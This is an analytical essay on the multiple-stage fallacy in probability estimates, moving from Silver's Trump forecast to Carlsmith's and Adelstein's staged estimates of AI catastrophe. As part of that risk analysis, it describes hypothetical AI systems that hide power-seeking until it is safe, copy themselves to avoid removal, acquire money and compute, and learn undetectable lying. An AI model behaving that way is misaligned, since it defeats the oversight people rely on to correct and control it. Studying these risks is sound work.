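Both columns start from 50%. After four successes in the model, the last two stages have a joint chance of 5/6 × 6/7, or about 71%, which is close to the market price. The total for all six stages is 14.3%, within the range that Silver later found appropriate. This is partly luck, because the result depends heavily on how uncertain the forecaster was initially. If the possible success rates cluster around a half, with about two thirds of them between 0.39 and 0.61, the last two stages have a joint chance of only 35%, and the total falls to 2.8%. Silver's stage numbers therefore suit a forecaster who already had a good idea of Trump's strength, an assumption that is hard to defend for a candidate who had never held office.

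### Revealed strength and growth

The urn model would give the same numbers, so the fit does not show whether Trump was strong all along or grew stronger by winning. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam thought both were true, since whatever wins one stage helps win the next and winning also brings momentum.

Trump had some of his strength from the beginning, as he led the polls before passing any of the stages. In May 2016, according to ThinkAdvisor (2016), Silver said that party figures had missed the anger and alienation of ordinary Republicans and had not foreseen Trump's ability to appeal to them. A forecaster who had measured that mood correctly in August 2015 would have learned less from Trump's later victories.

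Other advantages grew during the campaign. Silver also pointed to countless hours of free airtime, which made Trump less dependent on advertising. Delegates are the clearest example, because each one Trump won counted towards the 1,237 he needed for a majority, much as a stolen password keeps working at later stages of an attack. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him.

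The departure of rivals is harder to classify, because it removed competitors but also let the opposition gather behind one person. Gasarch observed that many candidates had wanted someone else to attack Trump and so attacked each other, which suggests that the crowded field had helped Trump. In the week Trump's price on PredictIt fell to 44%, his rival Ted Cruz's rose from 14% to 34%. Bruce noted that success at one stage of a campaign can also reduce the odds at the next.

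The timing of the market's rise gives a rough idea of how much of it was growth. In mid-January, less than three weeks before the first vote, bettors already gave Trump 34%, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite to win the GOP nomination*. At most two stages were over, so Silver's stage numbers implied no more than 6%. Trump had no delegates yet, so the gap must have some other explanation, such as revealed strength or months of press coverage. By 25 February, when the odds reported by Fortune (2016) stood at 71%, voting had begun and it was no longer possible to separate the explanations.

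Silver also raised his forecast faster than the six stages implied. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces his later forecasts: 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. The January forecast is at least twice what the original stage probabilities would have given.

### Experiments in which people guess too high

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate the probability of a chain of events, which is evidence against the claim that splitting an event into stages always makes estimates too low. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

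In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) describe a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most people preferred this bet, which had a 0.48 chance of winning, to a single draw with a 0.50 chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet with a 0.52 chance, on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Tversky and Kahneman attribute these choices to anchoring, in which people start from the 90% or the 10% and don't adjust far enough. They expected the same habit to make planners too optimistic and to make people underestimate the risk that a complex system will fail.

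People can greatly overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports an experiment in which people's estimates for two independent draws were too high by 0.17 to 0.18 on average. More experience with the individual draws did not reduce the bias. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), Fischhoff asked people for the chance that three spinners would all stop on black. When the true figure was 0.002, even people who understood that the combination could not be likelier than its least likely part gave answers averaging at least five times too high. Describing the spins as a sequence that ended at the first failure made no significant difference. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) reports overestimation for both unique and repeated events, with and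 without causal links between them.

These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's main complaint. The marble and spinner experiments used independent events with known probabilities, so the product was the right answer, and people misjudged it when they guessed. Silver multiplied correctly, but he chose probabilities without accounting for what earlier successes would reveal or change.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that high guesses about the chance of passing every stage may sometimes be sensible. Suppose a burglar has a 90% chance of picking each of a safe's ten locks. If the locks are independent, the chance of opening all ten is about 0.35, and people apparently guess much higher. But anyone who watched a burglar open nine locks would conclude that the burglar was very good and expect the tenth to open too. If 90% is only the average for burglars of varying skill, the true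 chance of opening all ten is higher than 0.35. With one plausible spread of skill, where the density is proportional to the eighth power of the success rate, it is 9/19, or about 0.47.

Varying skill would also lower the chance of at least one success in several tries, so van Gelder's idea fits both of the errors that Bar-Hillel found. It does not justify the answers about marbles, though, because people who know exactly what is in the bag learn nothing new from a run of red marbles. Van Gelder suspects that they are carrying over a habit that works with burglars, but he offers this as a conjecture to test.

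### Does splitting always lower an estimate?

Yudkowsky advised avoiding this style of reasoning altogether. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that every probability in his estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, he had given a low probability that simulating a person would be too expensive, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He saw only one likely route to revival, and said he had wanted cryonics to work.

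Kaufman conceded that it is hard to absorb a surprise that has not happened, and that an early version of the estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone made failure 75% likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why the first point matters. If freezing and storage succeeded against the odds, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also improve the chances at most of the later steps.

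Kaufman also objected that two examples cannot show that a method usually fails. He pointed to sales funnels, in which a business estimates the share of people who complete each step towards a purchase and multiplies the shares, with fairly good results. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, split questions into stages all the time. Funnels suit the method because the rates are already conditional when a business measures each one among the people who reached that step. Silver had no such record of earlier candidates like Trump, so he had to imagine the later stages.

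Splitting a forecast into stages introduces no bias if the conditional probabilities are good, and it can correct people's inflated guesses about the whole chain. It can even give too high an estimate if the forecaster leaves out resistance that success provokes. The risk of underestimating is greatest when the forecaster knows little about the candidate's strength, judges the later stages from the starting position, and has no record of how earlier candidates fared once they got that far.

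## Carlsmith's six premises on power-seeking AI and Soares's objection

There is no record of earlier AI catastrophes, so anyone who splits one into stages has to imagine all the stages, as Silver did. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one much-discussed attempt. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems it could no longer control. Carlsmith tried to estimate conditional probabilities, judging each of six premises on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

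| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
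| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Highly capable" in premise 1 means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, business strategy, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith's 65% for this premise was his own forecast of AI progress. He gave premise 2 80% because he expected planning and awareness to be useful for many jobs. The remaining 20% covered the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do those jobs instead.

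Carlsmith found premise 3 harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Tests might also catch many dangerous systems before deployment. On premise 4, he thought some careless developers would go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest to follow. He discussed premise 6 only briefly. He thought that humanity losing power involuntarily would very likely be an existential catastrophe, which is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

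Carlsmith described his 5% estimate as unstable. Using low-end probabilities for every premise gave about 1%, while high-end ones gave about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread, but he noted that this missed some of the correlations between premises.

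Those correlations can matter a great deal. Suppose that either all the high-end numbers are right or all the low-end ones are, and that two forecasters agree about what happens in each case. If one gives the high-end case a 10% chance and the other gives it 25%, their totals are 4.9% and 10.8%.

### The biases Carlsmith conceded

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's three criticisms of Silver's forecast and listed much the same biases in his own method: adjusting probabilities too little when assuming the earlier premises are true, avoiding very high probabilities, and overlooking ways the outcome could happen without every premise holding.

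He accepted that the last of these applied to his estimate, which made 5% a lower bound. Someone might, for instance, deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity despite having little incentive to. He thought such cases would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

He replied to the other two that a short argument can hide conditions without removing them, so people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in a single step may not notice how many things have to happen first. He added that finding a bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

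As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to the systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%. If the longer list had lowered his estimate, the shorter one should have given a higher figure. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version should have given at least the 5.1% he got from six. The difference is small enough to be due to rounding.

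This is weak evidence that the long list did no harm, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six premises, was trying to keep his numbers consistent, and doubted that the exercise removed much bias.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

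Carlsmith's numbers don't follow this pattern very closely. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is 61%. Keeping that average in the three-premise version would have given about 23%, but he lowered the average to 36% and got almost the same overall probability as before. A forecaster simply choosing middling numbers would not have done that, although one deliberately matching an earlier answer would.

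Soares also argued that if the first one or two surprising stages occur, some underlying force is probably driving all of them and will make the later stages likely too. The future usually departs from any plan written in advance, so if it follows the first few steps, whoever wrote the list probably understood something about how events would unfold. Soares concluded that the later conditional probabilities should then be so close to 1 that splitting the remaining steps further would hardly lower the overall probability.

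Soares's numbers for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. He guessed that he would get a lower figure with six premises. He then chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He thought that both totals were too low and that the difference between them showed the bias in his own estimates.

Some of that difference comes from rounding, because Soares chose his six numbers in steps of five percentage points. Two premises with a joint probability of 95% need about 97.5% each, but a forecaster who enters 95% for both gets about 90%. These small errors matter most to people who think every stage is very likely, because probabilities near 100% leave almost no room for upward errors to offset the downward ones.

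But splitting cannot explain most of the gap between 5% and 69%. Soares and Carlsmith differed most on premise 3 (90% against 40%) and premise 5 (95% against 40%). Soares expected developers under competitive pressure to deploy systems with visible faults, and to have too little time to fix them before someone else deployed their own. Carlsmith replied that he gave more weight to hopeful possibilities on many points, including how hard the technical problem was and how well people would respond. He therefore saw a real chance that several premises Soares put above 90% were false.

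### Which outcome gets the long list

Carlsmith had also restated his argument in positive terms, as the chance that each premise would fail, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares answered that this did not help. In the positive version, humanity is safe if any one premise fails, so giving each of the six premises about a 50% chance of failing makes the chance of safety about 63 in 64.

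Soares suggested listing the conditions for survival instead. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers, which were not his own estimates, to show that the same cautious style of estimating can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one is broken into a list of conditions.

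Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival required all three conditions. Humanity might survive even if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, or if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. If survival were certain when all three conditions held and 50% likely otherwise, the total chance of survival would be 61%.

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives the probability of catastrophe only if catastrophe requires all six and nothing else. Carlsmith thought that nearly every plausible catastrophe scenario involved all six, and he did not believe that anything close to half the risk came from other scenarios. If half did, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

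The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, made a related objection to its framing. He compared the problem to a board game, in which good players think about how to reach a winning position. For AI, that would be a stable state in which no developer anywhere deploys a system that could disempower humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead lead people to ask whether a particular system, or set of systems, will take over. Lifland thought this made it easy to overlook how many developers there might be.

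The number of developers can change the answer a lot. If 20 developers each had an independent 3% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 46%. People tend to underestimate such probabilities, as they did in the marble experiments. Carlsmith agreed that the stable state mattered, but replied that forecasting a good future in general would bring in misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland's numbers for the six premises gave 30%.

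### Making the common cause a premise

Carlsmith did not accept that long lists are always misleading, because some claims require many separate things to happen. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on the next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster should split that prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith thought the skill lies in finding how many separate parts an argument really has.

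If one factor drives several premises, he recommended making that factor its own premise. For Silver's forecast, this would mean estimating how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then working out his chances if he was and if he was not.

We can do the same with Carlsmith's argument, using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly in general.

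| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They handle it badly | 60% | 85% | 60% | 30.6% |
| They handle it well | 20% | 45% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 40% | 16.2% |

In this example, the average probabilities for premises 3, 4 and 5 are the numbers Carlsmith used. Multiplying them gives 10.4%, but the true probability that all three premises hold is 16.2%. With his numbers for premises 1, 2 and 6, the overall estimate rises from 5.1% to 8.0%.

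This does not show that Carlsmith's total was too low, because he meant his numbers to be conditional already. In the example, the correct conditional probabilities are 75% for premise 4 and 54% for premise 5. If he believed in a common cause this strong, he should have raised lower numbers to reach his 65% and 40%. Readers can't tell from the report how much he raised them.

Carlsmith's candidates for a common cause were a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how the world responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. He saw no reason why the technical difficulty of the problem should be linked in the world to how soon the systems arrive. But a forecaster who learned that Yudkowsky was right about one would have a reason to trust his view of the other. All of this resembles hidden skill more than capability growth.

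A common cause can also make all the premises fail together. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) contends in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If Thorstad is right, premises 3, 4 and 5 all become much less likely. In an earlier review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad assigned probabilities of 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5.

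### Correlations among the reviewers

Twelve people reviewed the report, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. An analysis from June 2023 converted these to log-odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises across reviewers. Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

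If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of two or fewer negative ones would be 0.4%. The analyst warned readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The correlations are not independent, because a single very pessimistic reviewer can raise many of them at once. Soares had also given a joint probability for several premises, which the analyst had to split evenly between them, and this put high numbers in every column.

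A more basic problem with using these correlations as evidence about the premises is that they can arise just because reviewers differ in general outlook. If one reviewer gives each of two events a 90% chance and another gives each a 10% chance, the correlation across reviewers is perfect, even if both believe the events are independent.

If someone thinks the two reviewers are equally likely to be right, seeing the first event happen gives them reason to believe the pessimist about the second. For them, the chance of both events is therefore 41%, the average of the reviewers' 81% and 1%, not 25%.

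The effect is large in the reviews. Nine of the reviewers gave a number for every premise. Averaging their numbers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six numbers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice as much. Averaging first makes the same mistake as averaging over attackers with and without stolen credentials. The higher figure depends heavily on a few reviewers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a product of 44%, which accounts for more than two-fifths of that figure. The median of the nine products is 3.5%.

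A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also judged the premises in 2023. Their median probabilities for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six coming true was 1%. An analyst who had only the separate medians would have understated the group's own view by a factor of five. This gap doesn't prove a bias, because the product of the medians need not equal the median for all six.

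The June 2023 analysis attributed the pattern among reviewers to general beliefs that affect several premises. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas will tend to think both that safe systems are hard to build and that a failure will quickly become a takeover. Such a belief is difficult to revise by imagining that one premise has come true. A forecaster may have only a vague idea of the rival view that predicted the premise correctly, which makes it hard to work out what that view predicts next. But the forecaster can still give more weight to the people who hold it, just as a trader who has lost three bets against the market should hesitate before making a fourth.

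The analysis supported this with a result about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Suppose a fairly simple procedure produces an endless series of statements that are consistent with what the reasoner takes as its axioms. Write ψₙ for the nth statement and Pₙ for the reasoner's probabilities at time n. Then:

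Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ given ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

When the reasoner supposes that the first n statements are all true, it becomes almost certain of the next one as n grows, even if it would have thought that statement unlikely on its own and the statements do not logically imply one another.

This is a good reason to expect the later conditional probabilities to be higher than they first appear, but it doesn't establish how much higher after three or four premises. The urn model from earlier has the same limit, and in that model the chance of a fifth success after four is still only 5/6. Also, a person who writes a list of six premises is not much like a simple procedure that could continue the list forever.

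### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

Capability growth can substantially affect only one of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities, that of premise 5. Premises 1 to 3 concern what people can build and want to deploy, so an AI system gains nothing for itself when they come true. It first gains something when premise 4 comes true, so premise 5 is the first premise that growth could make more likely. Premise 6 is mostly a judgement about what is valuable, so growth would have little effect on it. Even if premise 5 were certain, the total would be only 12.8%, because the chance that premises 1 to 4 all hold is 13.5%. Growth alone therefore cannot bring Carlsmith's estimate near Soares's 77%.

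Carlsmith thought there was a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control. How far a system has moved towards taking control depends on what it holds afterwards, which the amount of damage does not measure. An AI system could crash a stock market and gain nothing, while another could steal a much smaller sum and spend it on computers to run more copies of itself. Carlsmith lists money, computing power, automated factories and influence over people among the things a system might acquire. He notes that a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to remove.

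The gains may also go to systems that took no part in the damage. Premise 4 counts the damage from all misaligned systems together, so many systems could cause the trillion dollars of damage without cooperating. Carlsmith describes systems that behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly is too risky. If other systems throw society into disorder, that risk may fall, and the well-behaved systems may start seeking power openly.

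One of Carlsmith's main reasons for giving premise 4 only 65% was that he expected warning shots from weaker systems well before any trillion-dollar failure. If premise 4 comes true anyway, the defenders have probably seen warnings and failed to respond well enough. A forecaster who then relies on a good response when judging premise 5 has to explain why they would do better the next time. Another reviewer, Nanda, suggested making warning shots a separate premise, which would make this easier to see.

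There are still reasons to expect a better response to a larger failure. Carlsmith thought that a serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans that would have been unthinkable before. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries like the United States, perhaps larger than was sensible. He also noted that fewer countries had nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950.

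But he had doubts about relying on this. Developers might fix the behaviour they had seen without fixing its cause, so a system punished for lying would learn to tell only lies they could not detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting when people would catch them, so warning shots could become rarer as the danger grew. Some developers might also continue even if everyone understood the problem. Governments still had not solved climate change, for example, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

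Soares expected warning shots to have almost no effect. He called the coronavirus pandemic a warning shot that cost about $10 trillion, and predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although he thought it had few benefits and only a few academics defended it. AI, by contrast, would have enormous commercial interests behind it. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but cited the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as evidence against it. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stopped it by shutting down the internet. He could easily believe that governments would then ban AI research and threaten to bomb anyone who continued it.

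Soares agreed that an event like that might be enough, but he did not expect one. He thought very few systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, because a small improvement in the quality of a system's thinking could greatly increase what it could do. AI development might pass through that range quickly. On this view, most failures that did a trillion dollars of damage would also kill everyone.

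This argument raises the probability of premise 5 without assuming that the system's capability grows. The system was strong enough to take over before it did any damage, and the damage is only evidence of that strength. Freezing accounts and shutting down data centres would then help only if the system needed what it had acquired at premise 4, just as resetting stolen passwords helps only against an attacker who still needs them.

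Carlsmith was sympathetic to the point about the narrow range. He said he had been thinking about raising his probability for premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment, but he did not give a new number. The table shows how different values for premise 5 would change the overall estimate if the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise 5 | Overall estimate |
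|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 40% (Carlsmith's number) | 5.1% |
| 70% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

Raising premise 5 from 40% to 70% multiplies its odds by 3.5 and raises the total from about 5% to 9%. The original 40% could be an average of two opposite expectations. For example, a forecaster might think a trillion-dollar failure is equally likely to provoke an effective response or to leave AI systems stronger. If the chance of disempowerment is 10% in the first case and 70% in the second, the overall estimate is 40%. The superforecasters were much more confident that people would recover, and gave premise 5 only 5%.

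### Carlsmith's later estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new numbers for the separate premises, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about the correlation. Premise 5 alone could account for the change only if he had raised it above 78%. Smaller changes to several premises could also account for it. For example, raising premise 1 to 80% and premise 5 to 65% gives 10.3%. Raising premise 1 alone to 100% gives only 7.9%.

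In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology being built by AI companies like Anthropic had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He did not tie this to 2070 or to the six premises, so it is not a direct update of the 5%. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making very advanced AI safe, which made him more pessimistic. The plan relied either on the problem being easy or on using weaker AI systems, which might themselves be unreliable or hostile, to solve it quickly. These are reasons to raise the probability of premise 3, and they would apply even if he had judged every correlation correctly in 2021.

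## A five-stage estimate of 2.6 percent and the dispute over it

Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses something like today's methods to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), everyone will die. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, disagreed in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want from it) will kill or disempower everyone.

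Adelstein listed five things that could save humanity. A catastrophe needs all five to fail, so he multiplied the chances of failure.

| What could save humanity | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3. Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
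| 4. People shut AI down after near misses | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

He used "ordinary training" mostly to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. He didn't think 2.6% was a small risk, and compared it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old.

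Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each of his numbers was conditional on the earlier safeguards failing. For example, the 80% for stage 5 is the chance that AI could defeat humanity once it has been built, has not been aligned and has not been stopped by a near miss. He thought Silver's forecast was different, because a candidate who had survived three stages would very likely survive the rest. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs.

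### Is it enough to say "conditional"?

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that telling yourself a probability is conditional doesn't mean you have updated it far enough. He accused Adelstein of all three faults that Yudkowsky had found in Silver's forecast. Liron Shapira, who gives catastrophe a 50% chance, had raised the same objection when he debated Adelstein on his podcast, Doom Debates, in the episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). But in a comment on Harms's reply, Shapira admitted that he hadn't been able to identify what was wrong with the stages.

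Harms's best evidence is a passage about people with higher estimates. Adelstein noted that Toby Ord gives about 10%, Carl Shulman 20%, and Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander about a third. He answered that if we take an outside view of each step, many are uncertain, so the total stays near his own. An outside view relies on general track records and other people's opinions instead of the details of the case. In a footnote, he added that someone who finds the details too hard and assigns 50% to each of the five stages would get a total of 1/32, or 3.1%.

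But that 3.1% comes from the number of stages, which was Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's six premises. The complaint fits Adelstein's numbers better, because the geometric mean of his five chances of failure is 48%, close to 50%. He wasn't simply assigning 50% to every stage, though, since the individual numbers range from 30% to 90%.

Giving 50% to every conditional stage also implies that four failures provide no information about the fifth stage. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 20% at every stage or 80% at every stage. The first stage still gets 50%, but the later ones should get 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, because each failure makes the 80% case more likely. The product is 16%, about five times the 3% that results from using 50% throughout.

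A commenter on *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* made a similar point about another of Adelstein's calculations, in which even a 90% chance of failure at each of five stages gives only 59% overall. The commenter expected the errors in those 90% figures to be correlated. They may well be, but correlation matters much less when the probabilities are high. If the true figure is equally likely to be 81% at every stage or 99% at every stage, the overall probability rises only from 59% to 65%.

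Harms gave an example in which taking the outside view at each step makes catastrophe look likely. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. Someone asked about 2093 might admit to knowing little about that year and put the chance of survival at 99%. Using 99% for each of the 100 years gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

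A total risk of 2.6% over the century would require an average survival probability of about 99.97% a year, and hardly anyone can intuitively distinguish 99.97% from 99%. The forecaster has also ignored the evidence that 67 years of survival would provide by 2093.

Outside evidence is easier to apply to the total risk than to individual stages. Adelstein cited a median estimate of about 5% among AI experts in 2023, and estimates usually below 1% among superforecasters. Because these estimates cover the whole risk, he could average them with his own without going through the stages. He noticed that such averaging tends to raise low estimates. In his example, someone who starts at 1% becomes a little less sure and moves 8% of their confidence to a risk of zero and 2% to a risk of 30%, which raises the average to 1.5%.

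### If ordinary training fails, will other methods fail too?

Harms asked why Adelstein had two stages for alignment. Together they imply a 91% chance that people succeed in aligning superintelligence (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Merging them leaves the total unchanged, but a forecaster may be less willing to assign 91% to a single stage than 70% to each of two.

He also found that Adelstein had counted the same evidence at both stages. Adelstein's reasons for optimism about better methods include steering a model with reinforcement learning, training it in many environments and reading its written reasoning. But Adelstein had already relied on these when discussing ordinary training, and stage 3 assumes that ordinary training has failed. Some of his other reasons, such as AI lie detectors and tools that show what a model is thinking, are more likely to be new.

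An invented example shows how much the first failure could raise the chance of the second. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is a hard problem. If it is hard, ordinary training and the better methods each fail 90% of the time. If it is easy, each fails 15% of the time. Ordinary training then fails 30% of the time overall, which is Adelstein's number. But once it has failed, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 20% to 60%, and the better methods fail 60% of the time.

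Adelstein's 30% for the better methods could still be right, depending on how much better they are than ordinary training. In this example, it would be right if they failed half as often, which means 45% of the time when the problem is hard and 7.5% when it is easy. That isn't absurd, since researchers who had watched ordinary training fail would know what they were trying to fix.

Harms gave several reasons for doubt. Researchers would have to find the better methods in time, and every developer that matters would have to use them. If the methods cost money or slowed a system down, competing developers might skip them. He also pointed out that someone could notice a system scheming without knowing how to make it stop, and that more training might only teach it to look better.

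Failure at the first stage may also help cause failure at the second. Adelstein hoped that AI systems would do much of the alignment research, but if ordinary training has failed, those systems may be misaligned too. Adelstein replied that AI might become useful for this research before it becomes dangerous, and that people could check its work. Harms thought checking would be much harder than that, because every part of an alignment plan has to hold, as in computer security, and understanding 90% of a theorem does not mean that it is probably valid.

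Whether 70% is reasonable for stage 3 also depends on which methods belong in stage 2. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader called 1a3orn argued that Adelstein had used "RLHF" as shorthand for all the current methods, including newer ones that use AI feedback to train a model to follow written principles. Harms accepted that he should have checked, though another commenter thought Adelstein had not used the word consistently. The broader reading makes the 70% for ordinary training in stage 2 easier to defend, but it leaves fewer untried methods for stage 3, so the 70% there is harder to defend.

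### Do near misses stop AI or leave it stronger?

Adelstein expected that before an AI system became able to take over, it would do something alarming and fail. It might make an unsuccessful bid for power, kill many people in some scheme, or try to take over in a test that it believed was real. He gave a 60% chance that people would then shut AI down. In his longer discussion, he called the odds about even, which would make the total 3.2%.

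Adelstein's single number for stage 4 covers all these near misses, though they would leave the AI in very different positions. A system caught in a sealed test gains nothing, and its developers learn that it is dangerous, but one that has killed people in the outside world may already have money, helpers or copies of itself elsewhere.

He did allow for one such advantage at stage 5. He originally gave AI a 70% chance of being able to defeat humanity, and raised this to 80% after learning that advanced models might soon run on a personal computer instead of in a data centre. But such a model would also be harder to shut down at stage 4, and he did not mention changing his estimate for that stage.

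Harms split stage 4 into five requirements. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Adelstein's own remark that five steps at 80% each give a combined probability of only about one in three, and called the 60% estimate insanely overconfident.

This retort has the fault Harms complained about. People who have noticed the danger and united against it are more likely to win, and people who have just won such a fight are more likely to keep the ban. Someone who gives each requirement 80% separately should therefore put the chance of all five above 33%. For that chance to reach 60%, the conditional probabilities need to average about 90%.

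His doubts about how governments would react are stronger. If AI helped to make a biological weapon, he expected governments to close civilian projects and devote large resources to their own, racing one another for a technology with obvious military uses. Later AI systems would then be stronger because of the near miss, even if the system that caused it gained nothing. Like Carlsmith, Adelstein cited the reaction to Chernobyl as a precedent for a shutdown, but Harms pointed out that many nuclear plants stayed open and that countries are still building new ones.

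The failure of stage 4 also affects stage 5. Adelstein doubted that AI could defeat humanity partly because it might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. Harms replied that by this stage nobody has stopped the AI, so it may not need to hide them. Accepting this completely would raise the total only to 3.2%, because Adelstein already gave the AI an 80% chance of succeeding at this stage.

### How far the total moves

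The table changes only Adelstein's numbers for stages 3 and 4. Every row after the first is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Better methods fail | Shutdown fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 21.6% |

Raising both chances of failure to 60% triples the estimate. But correlation among the later stages cannot bring Adelstein's estimate near the certainty in the book's title. Even if stages 3, 4 and 5 were all sure to fail, the estimate would be 27%, the chance that someone builds superintelligence and ordinary training fails to align it.

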